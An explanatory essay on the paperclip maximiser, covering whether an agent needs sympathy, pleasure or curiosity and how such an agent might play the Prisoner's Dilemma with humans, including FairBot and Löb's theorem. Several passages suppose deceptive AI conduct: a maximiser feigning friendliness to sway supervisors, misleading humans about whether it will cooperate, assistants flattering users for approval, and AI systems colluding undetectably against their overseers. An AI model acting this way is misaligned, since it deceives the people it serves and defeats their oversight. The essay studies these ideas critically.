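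Acting friendly is one way the agent can influence its supervisors. In the ore example, suppose a smile makes them one percentage point more likely to hand over ore worth 100 million paperclips. The smile is then worth a million paperclips, and the agent will smile if doing so means giving up fewer paperclips than that. It might smile just after making some paperclips, because humans expect it to feel pleasure then, although it feels none. It also would not feel betrayed if the supervisors broke their word.

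Natural selection, for example, produces effective designs without sympathy. Animals have not evolved to stop feeling pain when they are dying, even when the pain no longer serves any purpose, because relief wouldn't help them reproduce.

Yudkowsky thinks an agent without sympathy need not be an enemy. Unsympathetic aliens might, in his view, trade with humans and keep treaties for fear of reprisal, though they would never be anyone's friends. He doesn't think a safe AI would need sympathy either. An expected utility maximiser whose score included human welfare would help people without feeling anything, and he thinks human sympathy is not the only or most reliable way for an AI to be friendly. The paperclip maximiser gives people no weight in its score and has no feelings that could make up for this.

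In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) ran a small experiment that separates the two abilities. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could reach food at one end of a five-square strip, while its partner was stuck at the other end. Both lost energy over time, and a run ended if either agent's energy left the safe range. The first agent earned reward for keeping its own energy near a set level. It could also see its partner's "expression", an outward signal that depended on the partner's energy. It learned to infer the partner's energy from this signal by learning how its own expressions related to its own energy, an ability close to empathy in Yudkowsky's sense.

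When the researchers gave the agent this reading only as information, it didn't learn to help, and the pair lasted about 340 steps on average. When they instead added half of the partner's estimated need to the agent's own, the agent carried food across and the pair lasted about 2,150 steps. With both the information and the added need, the pair lasted about 2,800. The agent could therefore read its partner's need without being motivated to help. The result is not very surprising, since the researchers wrote concern for the partner into the reward, and it is little evidence of whether a large AI system would acquire such concern in some other way.

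### Whether happiness belongs to reinforcement learning

Yudkowsky explains the agent's lack of joy by claiming that "'Happiness' is an idiom of policy reinforcement learning, not expected utility maximization." A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust this rule, and pleasure seems to do the same job in animals. By contrast, if a plan produces fewer paperclips than an expected utility maximiser predicted, the agent corrects its prediction. The corrected prediction changes its next choice, so a painful feeling would add nothing.

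Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than the best humans without being happy or sad. They suggest that pain began as a reflex for pulling a limb away from damage, and that evolution gradually turned it into a central signal meaning "Don't Do That Again". They see pain as one way of learning from mistakes, and not the most efficient one.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the link between happiness and reinforcement learning an exact form. They define an agent's happiness at a given step as:

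*r* + γ*V*(new) − *V*(old)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *V* is its estimate, before and after the step, of the rewards still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, which researchers call the *temporal difference error*, measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. Suppose an agent expected 10, receives 2, and now expects 5 more. With γ at 0.9, its happiness is 2 + 4.5 − 10, or −3.5, so it is unhappy despite the reward. Daswani and Leike's example is an airline passenger who gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. An agent that knew its world perfectly would have an average happiness of zero, because its surprises would cancel out. Daswani and Leike leave aside whether the agent consciously experiences any of this.

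Under their formula, Yudkowsky's distinction looks less sharp than he made it. A paperclip maximiser also has an estimate of its future success, which rises when it discovers ore, so anyone could calculate the same difference for it. In a reinforcement learner, that difference drives learning by adjusting the agent's estimates and the habits that depend on them, while in the maximiser it is a by-product of a change in belief. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore strongest as a claim about how the agent works.

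Today's AI agents are not pure maximisers of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2009, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that the reward function defines such an agent's satisfaction, and that even a very simple agent of this type differs from a human brain in degree rather than in kind. On that view, Yudkowsky's distinction between humans and pure maximisers would group current systems with humans.

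There is some evidence of similar machinery in language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to estimate whether a model would answer correctly. Another small group tracked the temporal difference error, peaking when the model found a crucial step and dipping when its reasoning went wrong. The researchers called these "dopamine neurons", after brain cells with a similar role. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, they also switched off the 1% of neurons that best predicted success, one layer at a time. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary and make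 no claim about feelings, and a planner without feelings would also have good reason to track its chances of success.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that some older reinforcement learning systems look a little like the human arrangement, and that developers use the same kind of training for modern "reasoning" models. They doubt that this training produces a central system of pleasure and pain. They also doubt that such a system would be the most effective one, so an AI that reflected on its own design might not keep it. Reward might also shape a mind that doesn't enjoy reward, just as natural selection shaped people who use contraception. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a good result in everyday use doesn't reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

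The 2009 claim therefore distinguishes existing AI systems from people much less clearly than it distinguishes a paperclip maximiser. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether reinforcement learning has given any existing system something like pleasure. But an AI that did feel pleasure could still lack sympathy, because its pleasure might have nothing to do with anyone else's.

### Curiosity without enjoyment

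In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can investigate new things without feeling curiosity. Curiosity seems a harder case than happiness, because an agent that never investigated anything new would be stupid. But they say the human emotion combines investigating, enjoying it, approving of that enjoyment, and feeling some kinship with a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container. Only the investigating helps an agent get what it wants, and the agent can decide when to investigate by calculating the *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before choosing.

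Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximiser can build one factory. Site A will certainly yield 1 million paperclips. Site B has a 20% chance of lying over good ore, which would yield 3 million, and otherwise yields none. Without more information, B is worth 600,000 on average, so the agent builds at A. A survey would let it build at B when the ore is there and at A when it isn't:

0.2 × 3 million + 0.8 × 1 million = 1.4 million

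The survey raises the expected total by 400,000 paperclips, so the agent will give up any number fewer than 400,000 to have it done, whether or not it finds geology interesting.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could work out what to investigate even when the payoff seems impossible to estimate, as when a person pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds buried treasure. Human curiosity, they say, is already a set of guesses about what is worth a look, which evolution tuned on past cases. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding a hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. An AI could study the same record and adopt a policy of always investigating squawks, and of investigating patches of ground when that took little effort. It might well do better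 than people, whose curiosity about lightning was satisfied for a very long time by the idea that Thor throws it, and who are often bored by the far more useful physics.

The authors imagine trying to persuade a machine that wants only titanium cubes to adopt curiosity because it is so enjoyable. The machine correctly predicts that it would be happy afterwards but still declines, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser refused the staples. The authors compare the offer to a drug that would make a person feel delight whenever they opened a car door. People open car doors to go somewhere, and someone who took the drug might stand in the car park opening and closing the door.

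The authors allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their terminal goals, as happened to humans, so they don't predict that every AI will work by cold calculation. An AI rewarded for exploring might come to want to explore for its own sake, though they expect that this drive would not look much like human curiosity. This forecast about training is less secure than their argument that an agent can explore well without enjoying it.

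### Rewards that spread to other people

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that caring about others may arise more easily than Yudkowsky supposes. An animal's brain gets only a few basic rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but has to judge a vast number of new situations. So it learns a *reward model*, which estimates how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's internal description of it. An efficient brain will describe "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar terms, because keeping separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice as much storage and experience. The reward model then tends to score the two situations alike, so another animal's pain registers as bad even though every basic reward is selfish.

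Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". In Yudkowsky's terms it is a rudimentary sympathy, since it affects what the animal wants. The theory predicts that the feeling will be stronger towards more similar creatures, and people do empathise more with species that are more closely related to them. Rats will also refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit the theory, but they would also be expected if natural selection had favoured sympathy directly.

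If Millidge is right, an AI that learned from human writing and worked on human tasks might represent human experiences much as it represents its own, and come to care about them to some degree. He doesn't extend this to the paperclip maximiser, because an agent that can score any outcome directly doesn't need a learned reward model. He expects such an agent to simulate people perfectly and feel nothing for them. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the AIs that engineers are likely to build.

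Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that learning would remove the effect. If eating chocolate is rewarding, a young brain might at first expect a reward when it sees somebody else eat chocolate, but no reward comes, so the brain corrects its reward model. Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, makes the same point with tofu and feta. The two look alike, but adults don't like one just because they like the other, and the difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it is just as easy to learn. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes thinks this wouldn't last five minutes. Since adults do care about others, he concludes that evolution must have added some specific mechanism, which an AI would not automatically have.

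Millidge answered that people do become desensitised to other people's feelings with experience, as the objection predicts. He also suggested that the brain might use the signal before it fades, to reward shared happiness with a friend or pleasure at an enemy's misfortune. But he agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect from an AI, and offered it only as a starting point for designers.

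Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument when an agent's rewards really are selfish and it has plenty of time to learn. His objection is weaker when other people's feelings do predict reward. Developers commonly train assistants to win people's approval, and for such a system a satisfied user is a good sign of reward, so there is no error for learning to correct. The system might still come to value the approval and not the person. It would then flatter people whenever flattery worked, which is closer to manipulation than to sympathy.

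### Understanding pain without being moved by it

The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that technology will abolish suffering, thinks a machine indifferent to pain would be missing something it ought to know. In his lecture slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he complains that IQ tests are "mind-blind" because they ignore the ability to read other minds, which he thinks made humans so successful. In his view, a godlike superintelligence would have this ability in full and would weigh every point of view impartially, including a bumblebee's.

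Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013 in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, a LessWrong post that the user crazy88 co-wrote that year. Pearce maintained that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. His model for such understanding was mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else. For a person with a complete form of it, hurting somebody would be like hurting oneself. In Pearce's view, a psychopath may know that his victim is suffering and predict everything the victim does, but he still doesn't know what the suffering feels like.

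Yudkowsky replied to Pearce that the understanding that makes an agent powerful is the ability to predict. A paperclip maximiser could know what pain does in a brain, how badly the person wants it to stop, and why people write philosophy papers about how indescribable it is, so that nothing it learned later would surprise it. But it would lack the circuits on which pain acts in a human. If fully knowing a state meant being moved by it, he argued, no human could fully know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser without starting to make paperclips. He thought Pearce's view felt convincing because people use their own minds to imagine a mind that grasps pain, and this brings in their own urge to make the pain stop. He said he had given up the same view in 2003.

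Pearce may be right that the machine would lack a kind of knowledge, but he would also have to show that it needed this knowledge to make paperclips well, and he gives little reason to think so. He claims in his slides that an AI unable to treat others as having beliefs and desires would be a cripple. This is plausible, but an AI could meet that requirement by modelling people accurately. Pearce also says that a partial, selective understanding of others makes for better interrogators and torturers. He blames this on bias, which he thinks a fuller understanding would cure, but it still means that skill at reading minds can grow without any kindness. In the 2013 exchange he also remarked that heroin is said to bring bliss without desire, which suggests that feeling and motivation can occur separately in humans too.

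Another commenter pointed out that if a maximiser modelled a suffering person in enough detail, the model, and therefore part of the maximiser, might itself suffer. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid this. But unless the suffering part had some control over the machine's plans, the maximiser would use it to predict what the person would do and go on making paperclips.

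## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a paperclip maximiser

A paperclip maximiser that cares nothing for people might still find it worthwhile to cooperate with them, just as two firms that care only about profit can with each other. The hardest test of such cooperation is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his September 2008 blog post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky makes humanity one player and a paperclip maximiser the other. He thinks people don't feel the real difficulty of the game until they face an opponent this alien.

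### Why the prison story is fake

In the usual story, the police are holding two partners in crime in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one testifies against the other, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both testify, even though each would serve a year less if both stayed silent.

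Yudkowsky calls this story fake because it works only if the reader pretends to be completely selfish, which he doesn't think people can do. People have a sense of fairness and some sympathy, and the thought of a partner spending three years in prison bothers them. Testifying takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the partner's. Anyone who minds a year of the partner's sentence more than half as much as a year of their own would therefore rather stay silent, and has no dilemma. Yudkowsky observes that people who hear the story look for a way to make sure that both prisoners stay silent. A truly selfish player would look for a way to trick the partner into staying silent alone.

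In a comment on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Robin Hanson objected that the numbers in a payoff table are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player, so a sympathetic prisoner is playing a different game. He said that nearly every textbook gets this right but students keep mishearing it. Yudkowsky replied that this was his complaint, because teachers tell students that the numbers stand for everything that matters, then show them years in prison or dollars, which don't cover everything. Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky's example made the point clearer, but he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoners because beginners need something simple and vivid.

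The two men agree about the theory and differ only about how to teach it. Yudkowsky's example is better for thinking about AI, though, because readers who unknowingly bring sympathy into the game will tend to expect some from the machine.

### Substance S

In Yudkowsky's version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use the same substance to make paperclips. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each side chooses once whether to cooperate or to defect by seizing an extra share, which destroys some of the substance.

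| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the maximiser cooperates, humans save three billion people by defecting and two billion by cooperating. If it defects, they save one billion by defecting and nobody by cooperating. Defecting saves an extra billion either way, so it *dominates* cooperating. The maximiser is in the same position, with one paperclip in place of each billion lives. If both sides follow this reasoning, they end up with one billion lives and one paperclip, though both would have preferred two billion lives and two paperclips.

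The numbers are the same as in the prison story, if one counts how many of the next three years each prisoner spends free, but they now stand for human lives and paperclips. If humans cooperate, they lose a billion lives and the machine gains two paperclips, so sympathy can't remove the dilemma unless somebody cares more about two paperclips in another universe than about a billion people. The machine also has no feelings to spare. Yudkowsky says he chose the payoffs to make readers indignant that anything would weigh human lives against a couple of paperclips.

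He also rules out the usual ways of escaping the dilemma. Humans can't bribe or threaten the maximiser, because it values only the paperclips in its own universe, and the two sides have never met before and never will again. One commenter pointed out that real criminals escape the dilemma by punishing informers, but that changes the payoffs. Another reader suggested putting a bomb on each side's pile of substance S and giving the detonator to the other side. This might well work, but it also replaces the game with an easier one.

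Several commenters took the lesson to be that humans should defect. Yudkowsky replied, "I didn't say I would defect." When another reader asked whether anyone could trust him with the future of the human race, he joked that he had been waiting for someone to accuse him of antisocial behaviour for hinting that he might cooperate. To justify cooperating, he would need a reason to expect a machine with no sympathy to cooperate in return.

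### Players who think alike

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter had proposed such a reason in a magazine column in 1983. He gives the example, in *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985), of a schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in another who both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetrical game, two players who reason correctly will also reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each cooperates. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason like this and can count on one another to do so.

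Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends he considered very bright. Each sent him one choice, which counted against all 19 others. A pair who both cooperated got $3 each, a pair who both defected got $1 each, and if they differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. They would have received $57 each if all had cooperated, and $19 each if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter was dismayed. Even some of the cooperators hadn't followed his reasoning. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

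One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that the others felt much the same, and worked out what he would earn against six or seven cooperators. Defecting earned more, as it always does when the calculation treats the other players' choices as independent of one's own. Hofstadter thought Buresh should also have assumed that the others would make the same calculation.

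Hofstadter's superrationality seems hard to apply to a paperclip maximiser, because he assumes that a valid argument must be "universally compelling", whereas Yudkowsky holds that no argument compels every possible mind. The two positions are closer than they look, because superrational players don't have to want the same things. Humans and the maximiser value different outcomes, but their payoffs have the same structure, so they will choose alike if they use the same method to work out how to get what they want. However, intelligence may not guarantee that they use the same method, since philosophers who understand the game well disagree about how to play it.

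How much alike the players have to be depends on the payoffs. Let *r* be the chance that the other side's choice matches one's own, whichever choice one makes. In billions of lives for the humans, or in paperclips for the maximiser, the expected results are:

Cooperate: *r* × 2 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 2*r*

Defect: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 3 = 3 − 2*r*

Cooperating is expected to save more people than defecting when 2*r* is greater than 3 − 2*r*, or when *r* is above 3/4. If humans think there is a 90% chance that the maximiser's choice will match theirs, they can expect to save 1.8 billion people by cooperating and 1.2 billion by defecting. At 60%, they can expect to save 1.2 billion by cooperating and 1.8 billion by defecting.

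Being confident about what the maximiser will do isn't enough to justify cooperating with it. Suppose humans are 90% sure that it will defect, whatever they choose. Its choice will then match theirs 90% of the time if they defect, but only 10% of the time if they cooperate. The average is 50%, as it is for any opponent whose choice has no connection with one's own, which is too low for cooperation.

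In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis used the same average to find a general rule. The average has to be greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the amount a player gains by defecting divided by the amount the player gains if the other cooperates. With substance S, r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4, as before. In Lewis's own example, a player gains a thousand dollars by defecting and a million from the other's cooperation, so the threshold is only 50.05%, and even a very poor likeness would be enough.

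Hofstadter also describes a related game in which players can lose confidence in each other. Twenty people each receive $1,000 if nobody presses a button, but anyone who presses it gets $100 and leaves the rest with nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice until a player suspects that somebody might waver, begins to waver too, realises that everyone else is probably having the same thought, and presses. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks that brighter players fall into it faster. A player who had never met the opponent and knew only that it wanted paperclips would have many reasons to start doubting.

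### Why a causal decision theorist still defects

Lewis worked out the threshold but thought a rational player should ignore it. He supported *causal decision theory*, which holds that an agent should judge an action by what it causes, not by what it is a sign of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at "a good outcome rather than evidence of a good outcome." If humans cooperate, that may be excellent evidence that a like-minded maximiser will cooperate, but it does not cause the maximiser to do so.

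If the maximiser will cooperate with some probability *q* that the humans can't influence, cooperating saves 2*q* billion people on average, and defecting saves 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, billion. Defecting therefore saves a billion more on average, whatever *q* is. Lewis said this held "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain to decide alike. He called the uncooperative choice "ratting" because he considered it rational.

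Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of *Newcomb's Problem*, in which a person can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the opaque box usually become millionaires, but those who take both argue that the million is either already there or not, so they may as well take the extra thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both views still have committed supporters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's choice takes the place of the prediction.

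The drawback of Lewis's view is that two people who hold it get 1 each when they play each other, whereas two of Hofstadter's players would get 2 each. A causal decision theorist can correctly reply that neither of them could have got 2 by acting differently, because the other would have defected anyway.

The dispute affects the definition of the paperclip maximiser, because the formula for its choices contains the probability of an outcome given an action, and "given" can mean two things. If it means how likely the outcome is once one learns that the agent has taken the action, a maximiser will cooperate with an opponent that is similar enough to it. If it means how likely the action is to cause the outcome, the maximiser will defect even against a perfect replica of itself. An agent that wants only paperclips can therefore either cooperate or defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a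 2026 paper that uses the same payoffs, reports that current language models reason sometimes causally and sometimes from the correlation between the players' choices.

Yudkowsky favours taking one box in Newcomb's Problem. In the comments on his follow-up post, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he said he would cooperate with the maximiser if he thought it would take only one box with him as the predictor. The machine would have to choose as though his prediction depended on its choice, and he would have to be able to tell that it will do so. One reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't assume a paperclip maximiser makes decisions the way he does when he hasn't seen its code.

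### Programs that read each other

Suppose each side hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither side would do better by replacing its own.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and nobody can exploit one, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But Critch shows in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Two researchers came up with the idea independently in the 1980s, but one wrote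 the program in BASIC and the other used a formula of mathematical logic, so their CliqueBots would have defected against each other.

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

FairBot avoids both problems. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can also be used to reason about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects. What two FairBots will do is less clear, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

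*Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. It states that if Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. So it can prove that sentence only for statements it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are supposed to be reliable. For example, it can't prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" unless it can also prove that 0 = 1.

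Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. For the same reason, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true.
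4. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence in step 3, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot doesn't look for a proof that it should defect and does so only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues extended the result to a family of programs. They also showed that two FairBots can cooperate without sharing a programming language, or even exactly the same axioms.

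The proof doesn't depend on what the players want, so one FairBot could act for humanity and the other for the paperclip maximiser. If the maximiser knows that the humans are running FairBot, it has a good reason to do the same, because it would get two paperclips with a FairBot but only one with a program that always defects. Even a causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning, because the humans' program reads the maximiser's code before choosing, so the choice of code affects what the humans' program does. However, cooperation isn't the only equilibrium. If the humans submit a program that always defects, the maximiser can't get more than one paperclip whatever it submits, so it may as well defect too.

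FairBot's one weakness as a bargainer is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. With substance S, defecting against such a program would save another billion lives. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

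| Humans' program | Maximiser's program | Lives saved | Paperclips gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | 2 billion | 2 |
| FairBot | Always defects | 1 billion | 1 |
| CliqueBot | FairBot | 1 billion | 1 |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | 2 billion | 2 |
| Always cooperates | PrudentBot | 0 | 3 |

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues address the concern that taking advantage of a trusting opponent may seem unkind, using the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't, and in that sense it cooperates. The person could cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends, but nobody feels obliged to. A paperclip maximiser would presumably feel no more obligation to humans who trusted it unconditionally.

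The original FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports computer-checked results about programs with limited resources. Some pairings remain undecided, all because it is not known whether a system can show, within its limit, that a given false statement has no short proof.

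*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another program, which tries to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is close to Hofstadter's reasoning. Simulation can also work. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but occasionally act without running it so that two of them don't simulate each other for ever.

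### Why humans can't do the same

All these programs need to read their opponent's source code, which humans don't have. People can often predict one another, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as at least "translucent", and adds that firms and countries may be more transparent because they sometimes have to deliberate in public. Levine mentions tone of voice and facial expressions as partial substitutes for source code, along with costlier ones such as contracts, treaties and audits. A paperclip maximiser would smile whenever smiling led to more paperclips, so its facial expressions would be misleading. LaVictoire and colleagues note that even artificial agents would rarely be able to read each other's source code, and they treat this ability as a limiting case.

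Humans might not gain much from having the maximiser's code, either. If developers had trained it as they train today's systems, nobody would know how to use its billions of numbers to prove what it will do. If the humans can't tell what the machine will do, their choice can't depend on it, so the machine gains a paperclip by defecting, even if it can predict the humans perfectly. The maximiser would therefore have a reason to help them understand it, since it gets two paperclips if they can verify that it will cooperate and they cooperate too. But it would also have a reason to deceive them, since it gets three if it defects after convincing them that it will cooperate.

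Something short of a proof might be enough. Levine points to *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An agent could use it to estimate the probability that an unfamiliar program will cooperate. With the substance S payoffs, this would justify cooperating only if the agent's estimate were correlated with what the other program would actually do.

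Two AI systems that can read each other may find it much easier to cooperate than humans do. Levine warns that they could use the same transparency to collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. FairBot shows that agents without sympathy can cooperate, but they won't necessarily cooperate with humans.

### A hundred rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can have a reason to cooperate without reading each other's code. In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Yudkowsky posted the next day, humans and the maximiser play exactly 100 rounds, with millions of lives at stake in each round instead of billions. If both cooperate throughout, they save 200 million people and make 200 paperclips, twice as much as if both defect throughout. Tit for Tat, a famous strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other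 player's previous move.

According to classical game theory, two rational players should still defect in all 100 rounds. In the last round, neither has to fear retaliation, so both defect. In round 99 they both know this, so nothing they do can affect the last round, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yudkowsky put this argument to the readers who had wanted to defect in the single game. He thought they were inconsistent if they accepted defection in that game but found excuses to reject it in the 100-round one.

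The charge is not very convincing. In the single game, players need to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting gets them more. The argument about 100 rounds needs much stronger assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational in the classical sense, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each must also keep believing that the other is rational in this sense even after a long run of cooperation, which no such player would have joined.

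A small doubt about whether the maximiser will always defect is enough to change the result. Suppose humans think that it is either playing Tit for Tat, with probability *p*, or defecting every time. Against Tit for Tat, they save 200 million people if they play Tit for Tat themselves and 102 million if they always defect. Against constant defection, they save 99 million with Tit for Tat and 100 million if they always defect. Tit for Tat therefore saves more people on average if *p* is above 1/99, or about 1%.

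Yudkowsky said his rule about Newcomb's Problem applied equally to every round, but that he might well switch to Tit for Tat if the machine didn't behave as he expected.

If the players don't know which round will be the last, they cannot reason backwards from it. Suppose each player responds to a single defection by defecting from then on. A maximiser that defects gains one extra paperclip now and loses one in every later round. If the chance of another round is always 50%, it can expect one more round on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. At any higher chance, it does better to cooperate. A paperclip maximiser could therefore cooperate for a very long time with people it cares nothing about, but only while it expects to need their cooperation again and they have enough power to withhold it.

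## The view that greater intelligence would bring better values

Many people who hear about the paperclip maximiser object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that paperclips are no reason to do it. Yudkowsky still believed this when he argued with Bostrom in 1998. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he learned in 1996 about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and argued that being a good person takes wisdom rather than intelligence, he thought the questioner was in denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

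By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument, which he called "formal", that people should build a superintelligence. He reasoned that if life has meaning, a superintelligence will discover what is right better than people can, and do it. If life has no meaning, nothing of value is lost whatever the superintelligence does.

The argument leaves out the possibility that some things really are right and the machine knows which, but does something else. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says he missed this because he had equated what is right with a "universally compelling argument", without noticing or justifying the step. He gave this up in the early 2000s, when he saw that for any superintelligence that does the right thing, someone could build a slightly altered one that doesn't. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he adds that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality". Someone who cannot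 explain what moral judgement is can easily believe that it will have whatever effect they hope for.

Several philosophers have better arguments for the view than he had in 1997.

### Moral facts that motivate

A moral realist can fill the gap by adding that moral facts move whoever understands them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the three claims this requires:

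- *Moral realism*: there are moral facts that don't depend on anybody's goals.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those facts are.
- *Moral internalism*: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute all three claims. If the first claim had a 60% chance of being true, and each later claim had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 22%.

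Most people who say that torturing a child is wrong think they are stating a fact, and they expect anyone who recognises that fact to stop. Some philosophers have tried to show that reason alone leads every agent to morality. *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's defence of orthogonality, mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, and must therefore claim a right to both. Because it claims this right simply as an agent, Gewirth argued, it must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict itself.

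A paperclip maximiser does need to be free and in working order, but it only has to predict that it will make fewer paperclips if somebody locks it up. Unless it also claims that others *ought* to leave it free, consistency doesn't require it to accept that it ought to leave them free.

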